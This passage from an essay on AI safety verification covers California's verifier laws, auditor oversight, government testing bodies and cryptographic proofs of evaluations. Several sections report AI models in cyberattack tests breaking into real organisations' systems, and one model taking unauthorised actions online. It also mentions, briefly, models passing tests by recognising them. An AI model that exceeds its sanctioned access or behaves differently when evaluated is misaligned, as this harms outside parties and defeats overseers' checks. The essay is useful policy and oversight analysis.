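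Assigning verifiers at random, as the researchers did in Gujarat, would remove that choice. Scholl objects that this would also end the competition meant to make verifiers improve their tests, since a better test would no longer attract customers. A vigilant payment could give them another reason to improve. A verifier that missed a fault would lose money regardless of how it got the work, and one with better tests would miss fewer faults. The payment could come from pooled funding.

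### California's two laws

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, a law on IVOs, and AB 1405, a law on AI auditors. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Fathom sponsored SB 813. Legislators rewrote the bill several times, so some descriptions of it are out of date. For example, a 15 September summary on GovBuddy, a website that tracks legislation, still described a state commission that the legislature had removed, even though the final text appeared below it.

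The final text of SB 813 does not require anyone to hire an IVO or undergo an audit before developing or releasing an AI system. California's Government Operations Agency will designate the IVOs. Applicants must show that they are competent and explain which tests and methods they propose to use. The law does not limit the number of IVOs. It also lacks the part of Hadfield and Clark's model that is supposed to keep competing verifiers from lowering their standards, because it does not set any outcomes that AI systems must achieve.

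The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* says the law takes effect on 1 January. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements, the criteria for choosing IVOs and the procedures for suspending or removing them. The law sets no deadline for designating the first IVO. Each IVO must report every year on its methods and changes to its funding, starting at least 12 months after its designation. If the agency takes until the 2028 deadline, no IVO will have to report before 2029.

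When writing the criteria, the agency must consider whether an IVO manages its conflicts of interest and is free from control by the developer it assesses. An IVO may accept payment from that developer at "reasonable market rates", as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The IVO may still hope for another contract, as it could under Apollo's similar rule.

The agency's procedures for removing an IVO must cover conflicts of interest, false statements, poor records, weak cybersecurity, failure to follow appropriate standards and conduct that casts doubt on its integrity or competence. The agency could revoke the designation of an IVO that passed a dangerous system if it decided that the IVO had worked incompetently. Hadfield and Clark would have the agency compare how safe different IVOs' customers turn out to be, but the law doesn't require this, so the agency may find it harder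 to penalise an IVO for poor judgement than for poor records.

If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A judge or jury can treat the audit as a sign that the developer was careful and still find the developer liable. The provision doesn't require an IVO to carry out the audit, so a developer could try to use another auditor's work in the same way.

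Earlier drafts offered verifiers and the developers they approved much more. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a version that gave developers immunity from civil claims if a private "multistakeholder regulatory organization" had certified their AI. The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield". According to the legislature's summaries of successive versions, a later draft replaced immunity with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to disprove.

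| | 2025 drafts | June 2026 draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would approve verifiers | Attorney General, for renewable three-year terms | An agency, using criteria from a new seven-member commission | Government Operations Agency |
| Whose standards verifiers would use | Mainly their own, under a plan approved by the Attorney General | Minimum and advanced standards written by the commission | Their own proposed methods, judged against criteria that draw on existing standards |
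| What a developer would gain in court | Immunity at first, later a presumption of reasonable care | No special protection | The audit counts as relevant evidence |

Immunity would have given a developer facing a possible $500 million claim good reason to pay millions more to the verifier most likely to certify it. If the system then hurt someone, the victim would have suffered for that verifier's leniency. Removing immunity weakened the incentive to shop for a lenient verifier, but it also removed one of developers' main reasons to use an IVO at all.

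The seven-member commission in the June 2026 draft raised a different worry about power. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that it would concentrate "significant authority" in seven people, who could not possibly know enough about every industry that uses AI. Encode, an advocacy group, was more concerned that the governor would choose five of the seven. The bill's author agreed to let the leaders of each house of the legislature appoint one member. The final law dropped the commission and gave its remaining work to a single state agency. That agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but the groups have no vote on which IVOs it designates.

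AB 1405 deals with AI auditors more generally. CIO Dive reports that it creates a state registry of auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. According to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), an earlier version would have let the public report misconduct by registered auditors, and the Government Operations Agency expected the programme to cost between $5 million and $10 million a year. A registry makes it easier for customers to find and compare auditors, including customers looking for a lenient one.

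Under SB 813, an IVO will have no power over a developer that prefers another auditor or none. That could change without a new law if insurers or large customers began to require an IVO's report. Developers would then need a pass from an IVO but could still choose which one, and they might start to favour the most lenient.

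## Who checks the verifier?

The threat of losing a licence restrains a verifier only if the licensing body can recognise bad work. In California, that body will be the state agency that designates IVOs. But the agency's staff could make mistakes or give in to political pressure, so someone should check them too, and the same is true of whoever does that, which creates a regress.

A society can end the chain by giving one body, such as a supreme court, the final word. Developers and verifiers then know when a dispute is over. But if the final authority is wrong or corrupt, nobody has the power to correct it.

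The alternative is to have several bodies that can each expose the others' mistakes. A developer could publish evidence that its verifier had made an error, a rival verifier could repeat the test, and legislators could question the regulator in public. None of them has to be trustworthy all the time, as long as they don't all fail together. But if two verifiers disagree about whether a model is safe, someone still has to decide whether the developer may release it.

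Each layer of checking usually takes less work than the one below it, because a checker can examine a sample of the earlier work. In Gujarat, the engineering colleges repeated only a fifth of the auditors' readings. But another layer adds little if it misses the same things as the layer below.

### Two checks with one blind spot

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a model has 1,000 faults and that each of two verifiers misses 10 per cent of them. If their mistakes are independent, a fault that gets past one verifier is no more likely than any other to get past the second. The share that both miss is then

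0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01,

or 10 faults out of 1,000.

Now suppose that neither verifier can find certain faults, perhaps because both use the same test suite. If s is the share of faults in this common blind spot, and m is the chance that a verifier misses any other fault, then

share missed by one verifier = s + (1 − s)m

share missed by both = s + (1 − s)m²

The table keeps each verifier's own miss rate at 10 per cent and changes only the size of the blind spot.

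| Faults in the common blind spot | Faults each verifier misses | Faults both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 50 | 100 | 53 |
| 90 | 100 | 90 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

With 90 faults in the blind spot, hiring the second verifier reduces the number of missed faults only from 100 to 90. A third verifier with the same blind spot would make almost no difference. A much worse verifier that missed half of all faults, independently of the others, would reduce the number to about 45. A regulator choosing a second verifier may therefore do better with a mediocre one that works differently from the first than with a skilled one that works the same way.

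The size of a shared blind spot is hard to measure because faults that every verifier misses don't appear in any verifier's records. A regulator could review failures discovered after release to find out which verifiers had missed them.

The same problem can affect whoever oversees the verifiers. The UK AI Security Institute is one of METR's donors, and the European AI Office is one of its clients. If either had to judge METR's work, it would already have a tie to METR and might share some of its methods.

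### The Irregular incidents

Verifiers can also cause harm. Irregular, a company based in Tel Aviv, tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. In 2026, models from four developers entered real organisations' computer systems during tests run with Irregular. The tests were supposed to simulate an attack on a fictional company, but some test environments were connected to the internet, and the fictional company's name matched a real web address.

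| Developer | Date it became public | What the models entered |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July | Systems of three organisations |
| OpenAI | 4 August | One website |
| Meta | 5 August | One outside service |
| Google | 18 September | Systems of three companies |

The developers gave different accounts of who was to blame. Griffin and Metz, in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*, quote a Meta spokesperson who blamed the incident on "a misconfiguration by Irregular". They also quote Anthropic, which described a "misunderstanding between our evaluation partner and us" and so accepted part of the responsibility. OpenAI wrote that a misconfigured test environment had let its models reach the internet.

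Google said its Gemini model had mistaken the three companies' websites for part of the test and stopped once it determined they were real. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Google also said the incidents caused no damage and the three companies had been told. Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test* reports that Irregular informed Google at the end of July, but that Google did not think it had to tell the public because the model had stopped.

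Irregular said in *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, that all the disclosures concerned one underlying problem in a single test scenario, and blamed "human oversight" for the choice of name. It said models had gone astray in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, which made the incidents hard to spot. Irregular normally has only 48 to 72 hours to complete its tests. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, also mentioned time pressure in November, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. He said that staff had not set up the isolation controls as intended, and that the company had fixed the problem the same day.

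Outside experts found the August account hard to check. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said that incidents with a shared cause are still separate incidents. Irregular did not say how many incidents there had been, and Woodward complained that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". Irregular wrote that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google did not confirm its incidents until the following month.

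Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that this was mainly a failure to manage a supplier, rather than four developers each losing control of a model. That is probably right, and it shows the danger of relying on one verifier, because a mistake at a single small company affected four of the world's leading developers.

Irregular answered mainly to the developers, who had hired it to test their models. The organisations whose systems the models entered had not agreed to take part, and at least one had not noticed the intrusion. AI evaluators have no accrediting body that could have suspended Irregular. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that in August neither Irregular nor the developers would say whether the police had contacted them or whether any victim was considering legal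 action.

The developers were also partly responsible. They chose Irregular and provided the models, and Anthropic had deliberately switched off its models' usual cyber safeguards for the tests. The developers could also examine the test records. Anthropic found its three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs, according to *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026). Anthropic disclosed them nine days after OpenAI reported that its own models had escaped from a separate test.

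The company being tested therefore exposed its tester's mistake, which is how several bodies are supposed to check one another. But Anthropic had an unusually good view of Irregular's work because it could read what its own models had done. A member of the public could not have found the problem that way.

Government verifiers can make similar mistakes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 model internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions there. In a technical report, the institute named the models involved, gave the number of incidents and the times it detected them, and promised an independent review. The Record reports that the institute found no harm and notified the people affected. Outsiders could check far more of this report than of Irregular's,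 although a commercial tester may need its clients' permission to publish as much.

### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues model their proposed "auditor of auditors" on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created the board in 2002, after the Enron scandal, because the accounting profession had largely supervised itself. The board sets standards for audits of companies listed in the United States, registers the firms that do the audits, and can fine or ban those that do bad work. It annually inspects firms with more than 100 such clients and inspects smaller ones at least once every three years.

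The board's inspectors select some of a firm's audits, often ones they consider risky, and examine the records to see whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. They do not repeat whole audits. In 2024, the auditor lacked enough evidence in 39 per cent of the audits they reviewed, down from 46 per cent in 2023. At the four largest firms, the figure for 2024 was 20 per cent.

These percentages show that licences, detailed standards and the threat of lawsuits do not guarantee careful work, even in an old profession. AI verifiers have none of these safeguards yet, so an inspector would probably find worse work among them. The percentages don't mean that the companies' accounts were wrong, and they probably overstate the problem across all audits because inspectors look for risky ones.

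There is some evidence that inspections improve audits. Several countries long refused to let the board inspect their auditors, so the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux could compare foreign auditors that the board could inspect with those it could not. He found in 2016 that auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. The two groups worked in different countries, so the difference may have had other causes too.

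An AI board could work in much the same way. Without running the model again, inspectors could learn from a verifier's records which tests the verifier had dropped, how it had scored doubtful answers and what the developer had asked it to remove. They would find it harder to judge whether the tests were any good, especially if most inspectors had previously worked for the verifiers.

The accounting board has been vulnerable to capture. Some of its former employees joined KPMG, one of the largest audit firms, and obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect. KPMG staff then reviewed and altered their paperwork for some audits before the inspectors saw it. A KPMG partner reported the scheme, and the firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

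The board has also been exposed to politics. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, appoints its five members and approves its budget and standards. New SEC leaders have repeatedly changed the board's leadership. The SEC replaced all five members in 2017 under Jay Clayton, removed the chair in 2021 after a change of president, and pushed out the next chair in 2025. That year, the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and give its work to the SEC, but the provision did not survive in the Senate.

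The board has nevertheless kept inspecting audits through all these changes. A compulsory fee on companies and brokers funds it, so no audit firm can punish it by withholding money. A levy on developers would similarly protect an AI board. But Brundage and colleagues want the government to have final approval of the AI board's standards, to give them legitimacy. A government could then weaken or politicise the test through the board, without pressuring any verifier.

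### Governments as verifiers

A government could do some of the checking itself. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared how nine industries divide audits between public and private organisations. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where accidents could hurt outsiders, safety was hard to verify, the information was sensitive and a few companies dominated the market. In nuclear cybersecurity, for example, public bodies judge the evidence and audit the auditors.

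Stein and colleagues recommend that governments take part directly in the most safety-critical tests of AI models, particularly those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private organisations, overseen by a public body, could test models from the outside and audit companies' management and security. This division would keep the most sensitive information out of the private market. The study describes how industries divide the work, but it did not measure which arrangements make people safer.

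Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of public employees to do this. Existing government bodies vary greatly in staff, money and legal authority.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to make a developer cooperate | None; developers volunteer | None; developers volunteer | Can demand documents and access to models |
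| Power to punish | None | None | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher |
| Resources | About $80 million a year | $10 million a year | More than 125 staff in 2025, many of whom do other work |
| Who controls it | A UK government department | The Commerce Department, with a growing role for the White House | The European Commission |

The EU AI Office has by far the most legal authority. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to use it to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models. The office can evaluate a model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, and the Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a dangerous model. A panel of independent scientists can alert the office to a risk it has overlooked, and a developer can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice. The office therefore has checks against doing too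 little or too much, but it is part of the Commission, which also negotiates trade with the governments of the countries where most frontier developers are based.

The UK institute has more money and technical experience than legal power. If it finds a serious problem in a model, it may still have to rely on the developer to fix it. No law would prevent developers from ending its early access after a critical report.

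The US centre is in the weakest position. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until autumn 2026, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. In April, the government dismissed a new director within days of hiring him, and his replacement left after a few months. Two former officials said the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

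CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report in The Information that three senior officials from the US AI testing centre will move to the White House. A White House official gave poor coordination with the Commerce Department as the reason. Critics told the Associated Press that political appointees might alter or suppress findings to please the AI industry. Others thought that moving closer to the president could give the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, since a better-funded centre can still withhold awkward results. As long as it publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell which of its findings reached the developers.

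A government that controls verification could use it to favour its allies. It might test a friendly developer's model in a week and leave a critic's waiting for months. The delay could look ordinary, so the critic would struggle to prove bias without knowing how long other developers had waited.

A government could also use safety tests to influence what AI systems say. The Chinese standard that requires developers to keep test questions also lists what models should avoid, including content that undermines the socialist system or damages the country's image. A model can therefore fail a safety test for expressing a political opinion. In the United States, President Trump ordered federal agencies in July 2025 to buy only language models that meet principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". That order covers only government purchases, but officials must still decide which answers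 are neutral. If a release licence depended on a similar test, officials would have great influence over what the public could read.

Limiting compulsory tests to physical and digital dangers, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, would reduce this risk but not remove it, because a determined official could call a political answer a threat to national security. Private verifiers give some protection, but much less if the same official could revoke all their licences.

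Some members of Congress want to give the US centre a firmer legal basis. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* describes a bill from February 2026 that would establish the centre in law and help the government hire technical experts. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that Cantwell, one of the bill's sponsors, published a wider framework in October that includes a federal role in testing. A law would make the centre harder for a president to close, but a president could still ignore its findings unless the law also required the centre to publish them.

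### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would make the federal government mainly an overseer of private verifiers. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the bill in the House on 23 July 2026 with five cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says the bill would place heavier duties on larger developers, including independent audits and safety incident reporting.

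Fathom (2026), which supports the bill, says the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work "does not hold up in the field". All licensed verifiers would apply one public standard, the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk. Fathom also wants the government to be able to make developers fix weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". Germer (2026), an accountant writing in a trade publication, similarly argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late unless developers keep records as events happen and the verification is truly independent.

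The bill is also meant to avoid differing state regulations. But if federal rules replaced state ones, the public would lose an independent check. Illinois's attorney general can currently act on an audit even if the federal government would prefer to ignore it.

The bill's prospects are uncertain. OpenAI supports it, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. But El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* reports that Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation, so supporters would have to change his mind or override a veto with two-thirds majorities in both houses. In October 2026 he created an AI task force that reports to him and put former SEC chair Clayton in charge. The task force has no announced role in enforcing the White House Accord.

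### Nuclear inspection as a model

Some people want an international body to verify AI, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA's inspectors check that countries without nuclear weapons are not secretly using nuclear material to make them. The agency has decades of experience inspecting governments that might be lying.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's director general proposes inspectors, and its board of 35 governments approves them. But a country can object to a particular inspector, and the agency then normally has to offer another. In September 2023, Iran barred several of the agency's most experienced inspectors. The rule lets countries keep out suspected spies, but also the people most likely to find something. OpenAI has a similar power when it approves the members of its assessors' teams.

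Inspectors report what they find to the director general, and the board decides what it means. If the board finds that the agency cannot verify that a country's nuclear material is all in peaceful use, it can report the country to the UN Security Council. The country can argue its case before the board. The standard agreement lets it take many other disputes to arbitration, but not this finding, which is the most serious accusation and one of the hardest to contest.

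The board's members are governments with their own interests. In June 2025, the board found Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Iran called the decision political. The inspectors had documented years of unanswered questions, so the decision had evidence behind it even if politics influenced the vote. But a country that distrusts the board's members has little reason to accept their decision.

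The countries with the most nuclear weapons face the fewest compulsory checks. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom may keep their weapons, and they accept inspections only at civilian sites that they choose to offer. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects only certain sites in those countries. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and later tested a nuclear weapon. The five treaty powers can also veto UN Security Council action against themselves or their allies.

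An AI agency could easily repeat this pattern. Most frontier developers are in the United States and China, and either country could refuse to join or offer only a few data centres for inspection. The agency might then spend its time inspecting countries with much less capable systems. If it gained access to the leading developers, each government would worry that the other's inspectors were stealing its secrets. Cryptographic checks might one day let inspectors confirm some facts without seeing those secrets.

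The agency's independence is still worth copying. In March 2003, its director general told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The United States, one of the agency's largest funders, wanted a different answer and invaded Iraq less than two weeks later. The agency could not prevent the war, but its finding stayed on record and proved correct.

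### Appeals, openness and expiry dates

An appeal would normally let a developer challenge a verifier that wrongly failed its model. Nobody has the same incentive to challenge a wrongful pass, because the developer is happy with it and the public doesn't know it is wrong. Allowing appeals only from developers would therefore tend to make verifiers more lenient. A fairer system would also let a rival verifier, an employee or someone harmed by the model ask for a review. It would need a preliminary check of the evidence, so competitors couldn't delay each other with weak complaints.

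Publishing a verifier's methods would make such challenges easier, but a developer that saw a test in advance could train its model to pass it. The verifier could publish its scoring rules before the test and keep the questions secret until afterwards. Even old questions about biological weapons might be dangerous to publish, so another qualified verifier could review them in private.

Whistleblowers can expose things that appeals and published methods would not, as the KPMG case showed. Protection needs to cover verifiers' staff as well as developers' employees. Otherwise, an evaluator working inside a developer for METR or Apollo could lose her job for reporting that her own managers had softened a finding. She also needs a reporting channel that neither her employer nor the developer controls, and a confidentiality agreement should not stop her from using it.

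Fixed terms would protect the people who run an oversight body if nobody could remove them early just for disagreeing. Members of the US accounting board have five-year terms, but in 2010 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let the SEC dismiss them only for good cause. Fixed terms also prevent anyone from staying in power indefinitely. If the terms end in different years, a new government can't replace everyone at once.

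Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse once the assumptions behind them stop being true. Licences and the law itself could also have expiry dates. A verifier whose licence ended after three years would have to show that its work was still good to get a new one, instead of keeping the licence until somebody proved that the work was bad. A legislature could also let a verifier's legal powers expire after five years unless it voted to renew them, so that the verifier didn't keep them simply because nobody had found the time to take them away.

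Expiry can give the verifier power too. If a developer must withdraw its model when its pass expires, the verifier can force a withdrawal by working slowly. The law could extend the old pass for a few weeks when the verifier is late, unless someone has found a new danger.

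## Can technical proofs replace trust in a verifier?

Most people who rely on a verifier's finding never see the evidence. They have to trust that the verifier tested the right model and reported the result truthfully. Cryptography and protected hardware could let them check both, so even a government or customer that distrusted the verifier could accept part of its report.

Suppose a verifier tests a model with 1,000 requests for help with biological weapons, and the model passes if it gives harmful help no more than 20 times. The developer doesn't want to reveal its model, and the verifier doesn't want to reveal the requests because the developer could train the model to refuse those particular ones.

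### Committing to a model and a test

A hash function is a program that turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing one number in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string. The developer can publish the hash of its model before the test without revealing the model. This is called a cryptographic commitment, because the developer can't later claim that it meant a different model.

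The verifier can commit to its questions, scoring rule and pass mark in the same way, so it can't make the test harder after seeing the answers. It has to attach a long random number to anything easy to guess before hashing it. Otherwise, the developer could hash every possible pass mark from 0 to 1,000 and see which one matched.

A commitment doesn't show which model answered the questions. The developer could publish the hash of the model it sells and send the questions to a safer one.

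### Proving the answers

A zero-knowledge proof can show that the committed model produced a particular answer, without revealing the model. The developer writes out the calculation as a list of equations that all hold only if every step is correct. It then encodes the numbers so that a single wrong step would cause errors almost everywhere in the encoding, which lets the verifier check a few random points instead of repeating the calculation. Random numbers mixed into the proof hide the model's weights.

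In the example, the developer would run its model on each of the 1,000 requests and return every answer with a proof. The verifier would check the proofs against the published hash and count the harmful answers. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) presents an early implementation of this kind of system. It also describes an extra proof that confirms the final score without publishing the individual answers. This extra proof is fairly simple for multiple-choice questions. But deciding whether a long answer about pathogens is harmful takes a person or another AI model, and somebody would have to prove or trust that judgement too.

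The proof hides the model from the verifier, but the developer still sees the test questions because it has to run the model on them. The verifier would therefore need new questions for its next test.

### Running the test in a secure enclave

A secure enclave can protect both secrets. The chip encrypts the memory of this part of the computer, so even the computer's owner can't read or change what happens inside. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes the loaded program and signs the hash with a secret key that never leaves the chip. Anyone can then use the manufacturer's public key to confirm which program is running, a process called attestation.

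*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes how a safety test would work. The verifier and a regulator agree on the test program and the questions. Once the enclave has started, the developer and the verifier each check its signed statement before sending anything. The developer then sends its model and the verifier sends the questions, both encrypted so that only the enclave can read them. The enclave runs the 1,000 requests and releases only the total, say 12 failures, in a signed statement that includes the hashes of the model and the test. This statement goes into a public log. When a customer uses the model, another enclave checks that the model's hash matches the one in the log.

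### What researchers have built

In 2024, South and colleagues tested a language model with only 250,000 weights, and each proof covered a single token, which is a word or part of a word. Proving a 100-token answer would have taken more than three days of computing, although several computers could have shared the work.

Later systems handle models more than 100,000 times as large. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that proves answers from a 32-billion-weight model on a single graphics processor (GPU). Solberg also summarises Anthropic's FlashProve system, which works on a model with 400.7 billion weights, about 16 billion of them active for any one token. The table also includes zkLLM, another system from 2024, which according to Solberg could handle models of up to 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes per proof. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of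 Inference* (2026) gives zkLLM's time on a 7-billion-weight model.

| System | Weights in the model | Reported speed | Keeps the weights secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds per token | Yes |
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 388 seconds per proof | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | 400.7 billion | About 111 tokens a second, working on 24 texts at once | Yes |
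| Attestable Audits (enclave) | 8 billion, compressed | 1.84 tokens a second | Yes, if the enclave is secure |

These speeds are not directly comparable because the systems prove different things on different hardware. For example, a Sable proof covers every token of a reply, while FlashProve by default proves only the next token after a text.

Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents. Proofs for 1,000 questions and answers of that length would cost about $64 and take 26 hours on one GPU. That is far less than the $300,000 or more that Brundage and colleagues estimate for even a limited audit, although an audit covers much more than one test.

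Sable is not yet suitable for a secret model, because each proof reveals a little about the weights. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal all of them, so he recommends Sable for open-weight models. FlashProve hides the weights but needs a lot of computation. Its proving time per GPU is 71 to 93 times the time an ordinary eight-GPU system takes to read the same text, according to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026).

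Both systems also change the model they test. Ordinary AI calculations involve rounding, and the results can differ slightly from one run to the next, so Sable and FlashProve replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. On a sample of ordinary text, Sable's version and the original chose different next tokens 13.7 per cent of the time. The score on a standard knowledge test fell only from 83.2 to 81.8 per cent, but how often the model refuses could have changed more. A proof about the whole-number version is therefore good evidence about a product only if customers use that version.

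Song's system avoids this by leaving the original model running and checking random parts of its work, with an allowance for rounding. But Song is an independent researcher whose preprint is new, and his main full test used a model with only 0.6 billion weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes lighter proofs that take about 12 milliseconds to check, but each one reveals some of the model's weights.

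Enclaves avoid the heavy mathematics, but Schnabl and colleagues' prototype was slow because it ran on ordinary processors instead of GPUs. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on a GPU without an enclave. The researchers expect that GPUs with enclave features could reduce the extra cost to about five times the normal price. The prototype also had to use a compressed model, which scored 51.4 per cent on a knowledge test, compared with 58.9 per cent for the original. A signed statement can show that a compressed model came from the original, but not that it is as safe.

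*AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, concludes that current enclaves are usually impractical for frontier models whose weights take up several terabytes. But developers have their own reasons to improve enclaves. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents the technology as a way to protect the company's model weights and its users' data.

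### What is ready and what needs years of work

In the Oxford-led report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) examine which AI agreements governments could check. They deliberately assume that technical and political conditions will be difficult.

| Agreement | Could governments verify it now? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
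| Share AI chips or knowledge of risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in AI computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Verifying a developer's safety controls is most like regulating what data centres compute. Cryptographic commitments are a mature technology, and some leading AI chips already have enclave features. But the approach Harack and colleagues describe would also need a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard, where a verifier could run secret tests on secret models. It would need ways to inspect the hardware in every relevant data centre and continually monitor it for tampering.

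As an alternative to enclaves, Harack and colleagues propose devices on a data centre's network that would commit to all the traffic passing through. They think these devices might take only several months of focused work to develop, whereas adding new functions to AI chips would take years. But they also list many open questions about the devices' cost and difficulty at scale, so the estimate of several months is uncertain. The whole timetable also depends on governments wanting to do this.

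### The arithmetic of random checks

Many safety claims concern what a developer does every day. Suppose a developer keeps a record of every alert from its monitor and promises that a person reviews each alert. A verifier can't read a million records, but it can check a random sample.

If a fraction p of the records break the rule, one randomly chosen record looks fine with probability 1 − p. The chance that n randomly chosen records all look fine is (1 − p)ⁿ, so

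chance of finding at least one violation = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of records that break the rule | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The number of random checks needed hardly depends on the size of a large archive, so 299 checks are about as informative for ten million records as for a hundred thousand. Random checks can therefore find common violations with little work, but they are likely to miss a single catastrophic one. If only one record in a million showed an employee switching off the monitor, 299 checks would have about a 3 in 10,000 chance of finding such a record.

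The formula holds only if the records are complete. If the developer never recorded the alerts that nobody reviewed, a verifier could check every record and find nothing wrong. Publishing a commitment to the records each night would stop the developer from changing them after learning which ones the verifier had picked, but it wouldn't reveal any that the developer had left out. The verifier needs a separate source to compare the records with. In the Hugging Face investigation, for example, Wijk and colleagues traced random messages back to the transcripts OpenAI had given them. The network devices that Harack and colleagues propose could provide another source, because the developer wouldn't choose what they recorded.

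The verifier must also recognise violations in the records it checks. If it notices only half of them, a 1 per cent violation rate is as hard to detect as a 0.5 per cent rate, and the verifier needs 598 checks for a 95 per cent chance of detecting at least one violation. The developer must not be able to predict or influence which records are checked.

Song uses the same formula to check a model's calculations. If a developer got half of them wrong, five random checks would find an error 97 per cent of the time. His system makes 105 checks in each of three groups because the developer's own proof determines which parts the system checks. A dishonest developer could secretly try new proofs until the checks missed its errors, and the extra checks protect against about 18 quintillion such attempts.

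With Song's default settings, however, a developer could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. This may be acceptable to a customer who mainly wants to know whether a company has secretly substituted a cheaper model, the kind of cheating Song targets. It is far too lenient for a safety test in which 21 bad answers out of 1,000 mean failure. Lowering the limit to 10 per cent would take 2,073 checks and about 6.6 times as much computation to produce the proof.

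### What a valid proof leaves open

If everything works, the public can be confident that this model gave 12 harmful answers on this test. The proof doesn't show whether the 1,000 requests resemble those a terrorist would make, or whether 20 failures is a sensible limit. South and colleagues acknowledge that an attestation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". A model that behaved well only because it recognised the test would still receive a valid proof.

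The developer's commitment may also cover only the weights, in which case the hash will still match after an engineer removes a filter or changes the model's standing instructions. Song's system would commit to hidden instructions as well. Monitors and account checks are separate systems that would need their own commitments and tests.

A developer could also test 50 versions of a model in private and publish the proof only for the one that did best. Requiring it to register every test in a public log beforehand would make this harder, but a developer that controlled its own computers could still secretly practise on similar questions.

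Proofs about training could eventually answer some questions that a test of the finished model can't. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 16 to 131 seconds for 512-token samples on models of up to 13 billion weights. Developers train large models on trillions of tokens, so a verifier could check only a small part of the training this way. A secret loyalty might depend on a few examples outside that part.

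Technical proofs could therefore replace trust in a verifier's report of a particular result. The verifier would also not have to take the developer's word that the right model was tested. Someone would still have to design the test and ask staff whether anyone ignores the monitor's alerts.

### Chip makers and holders of keys

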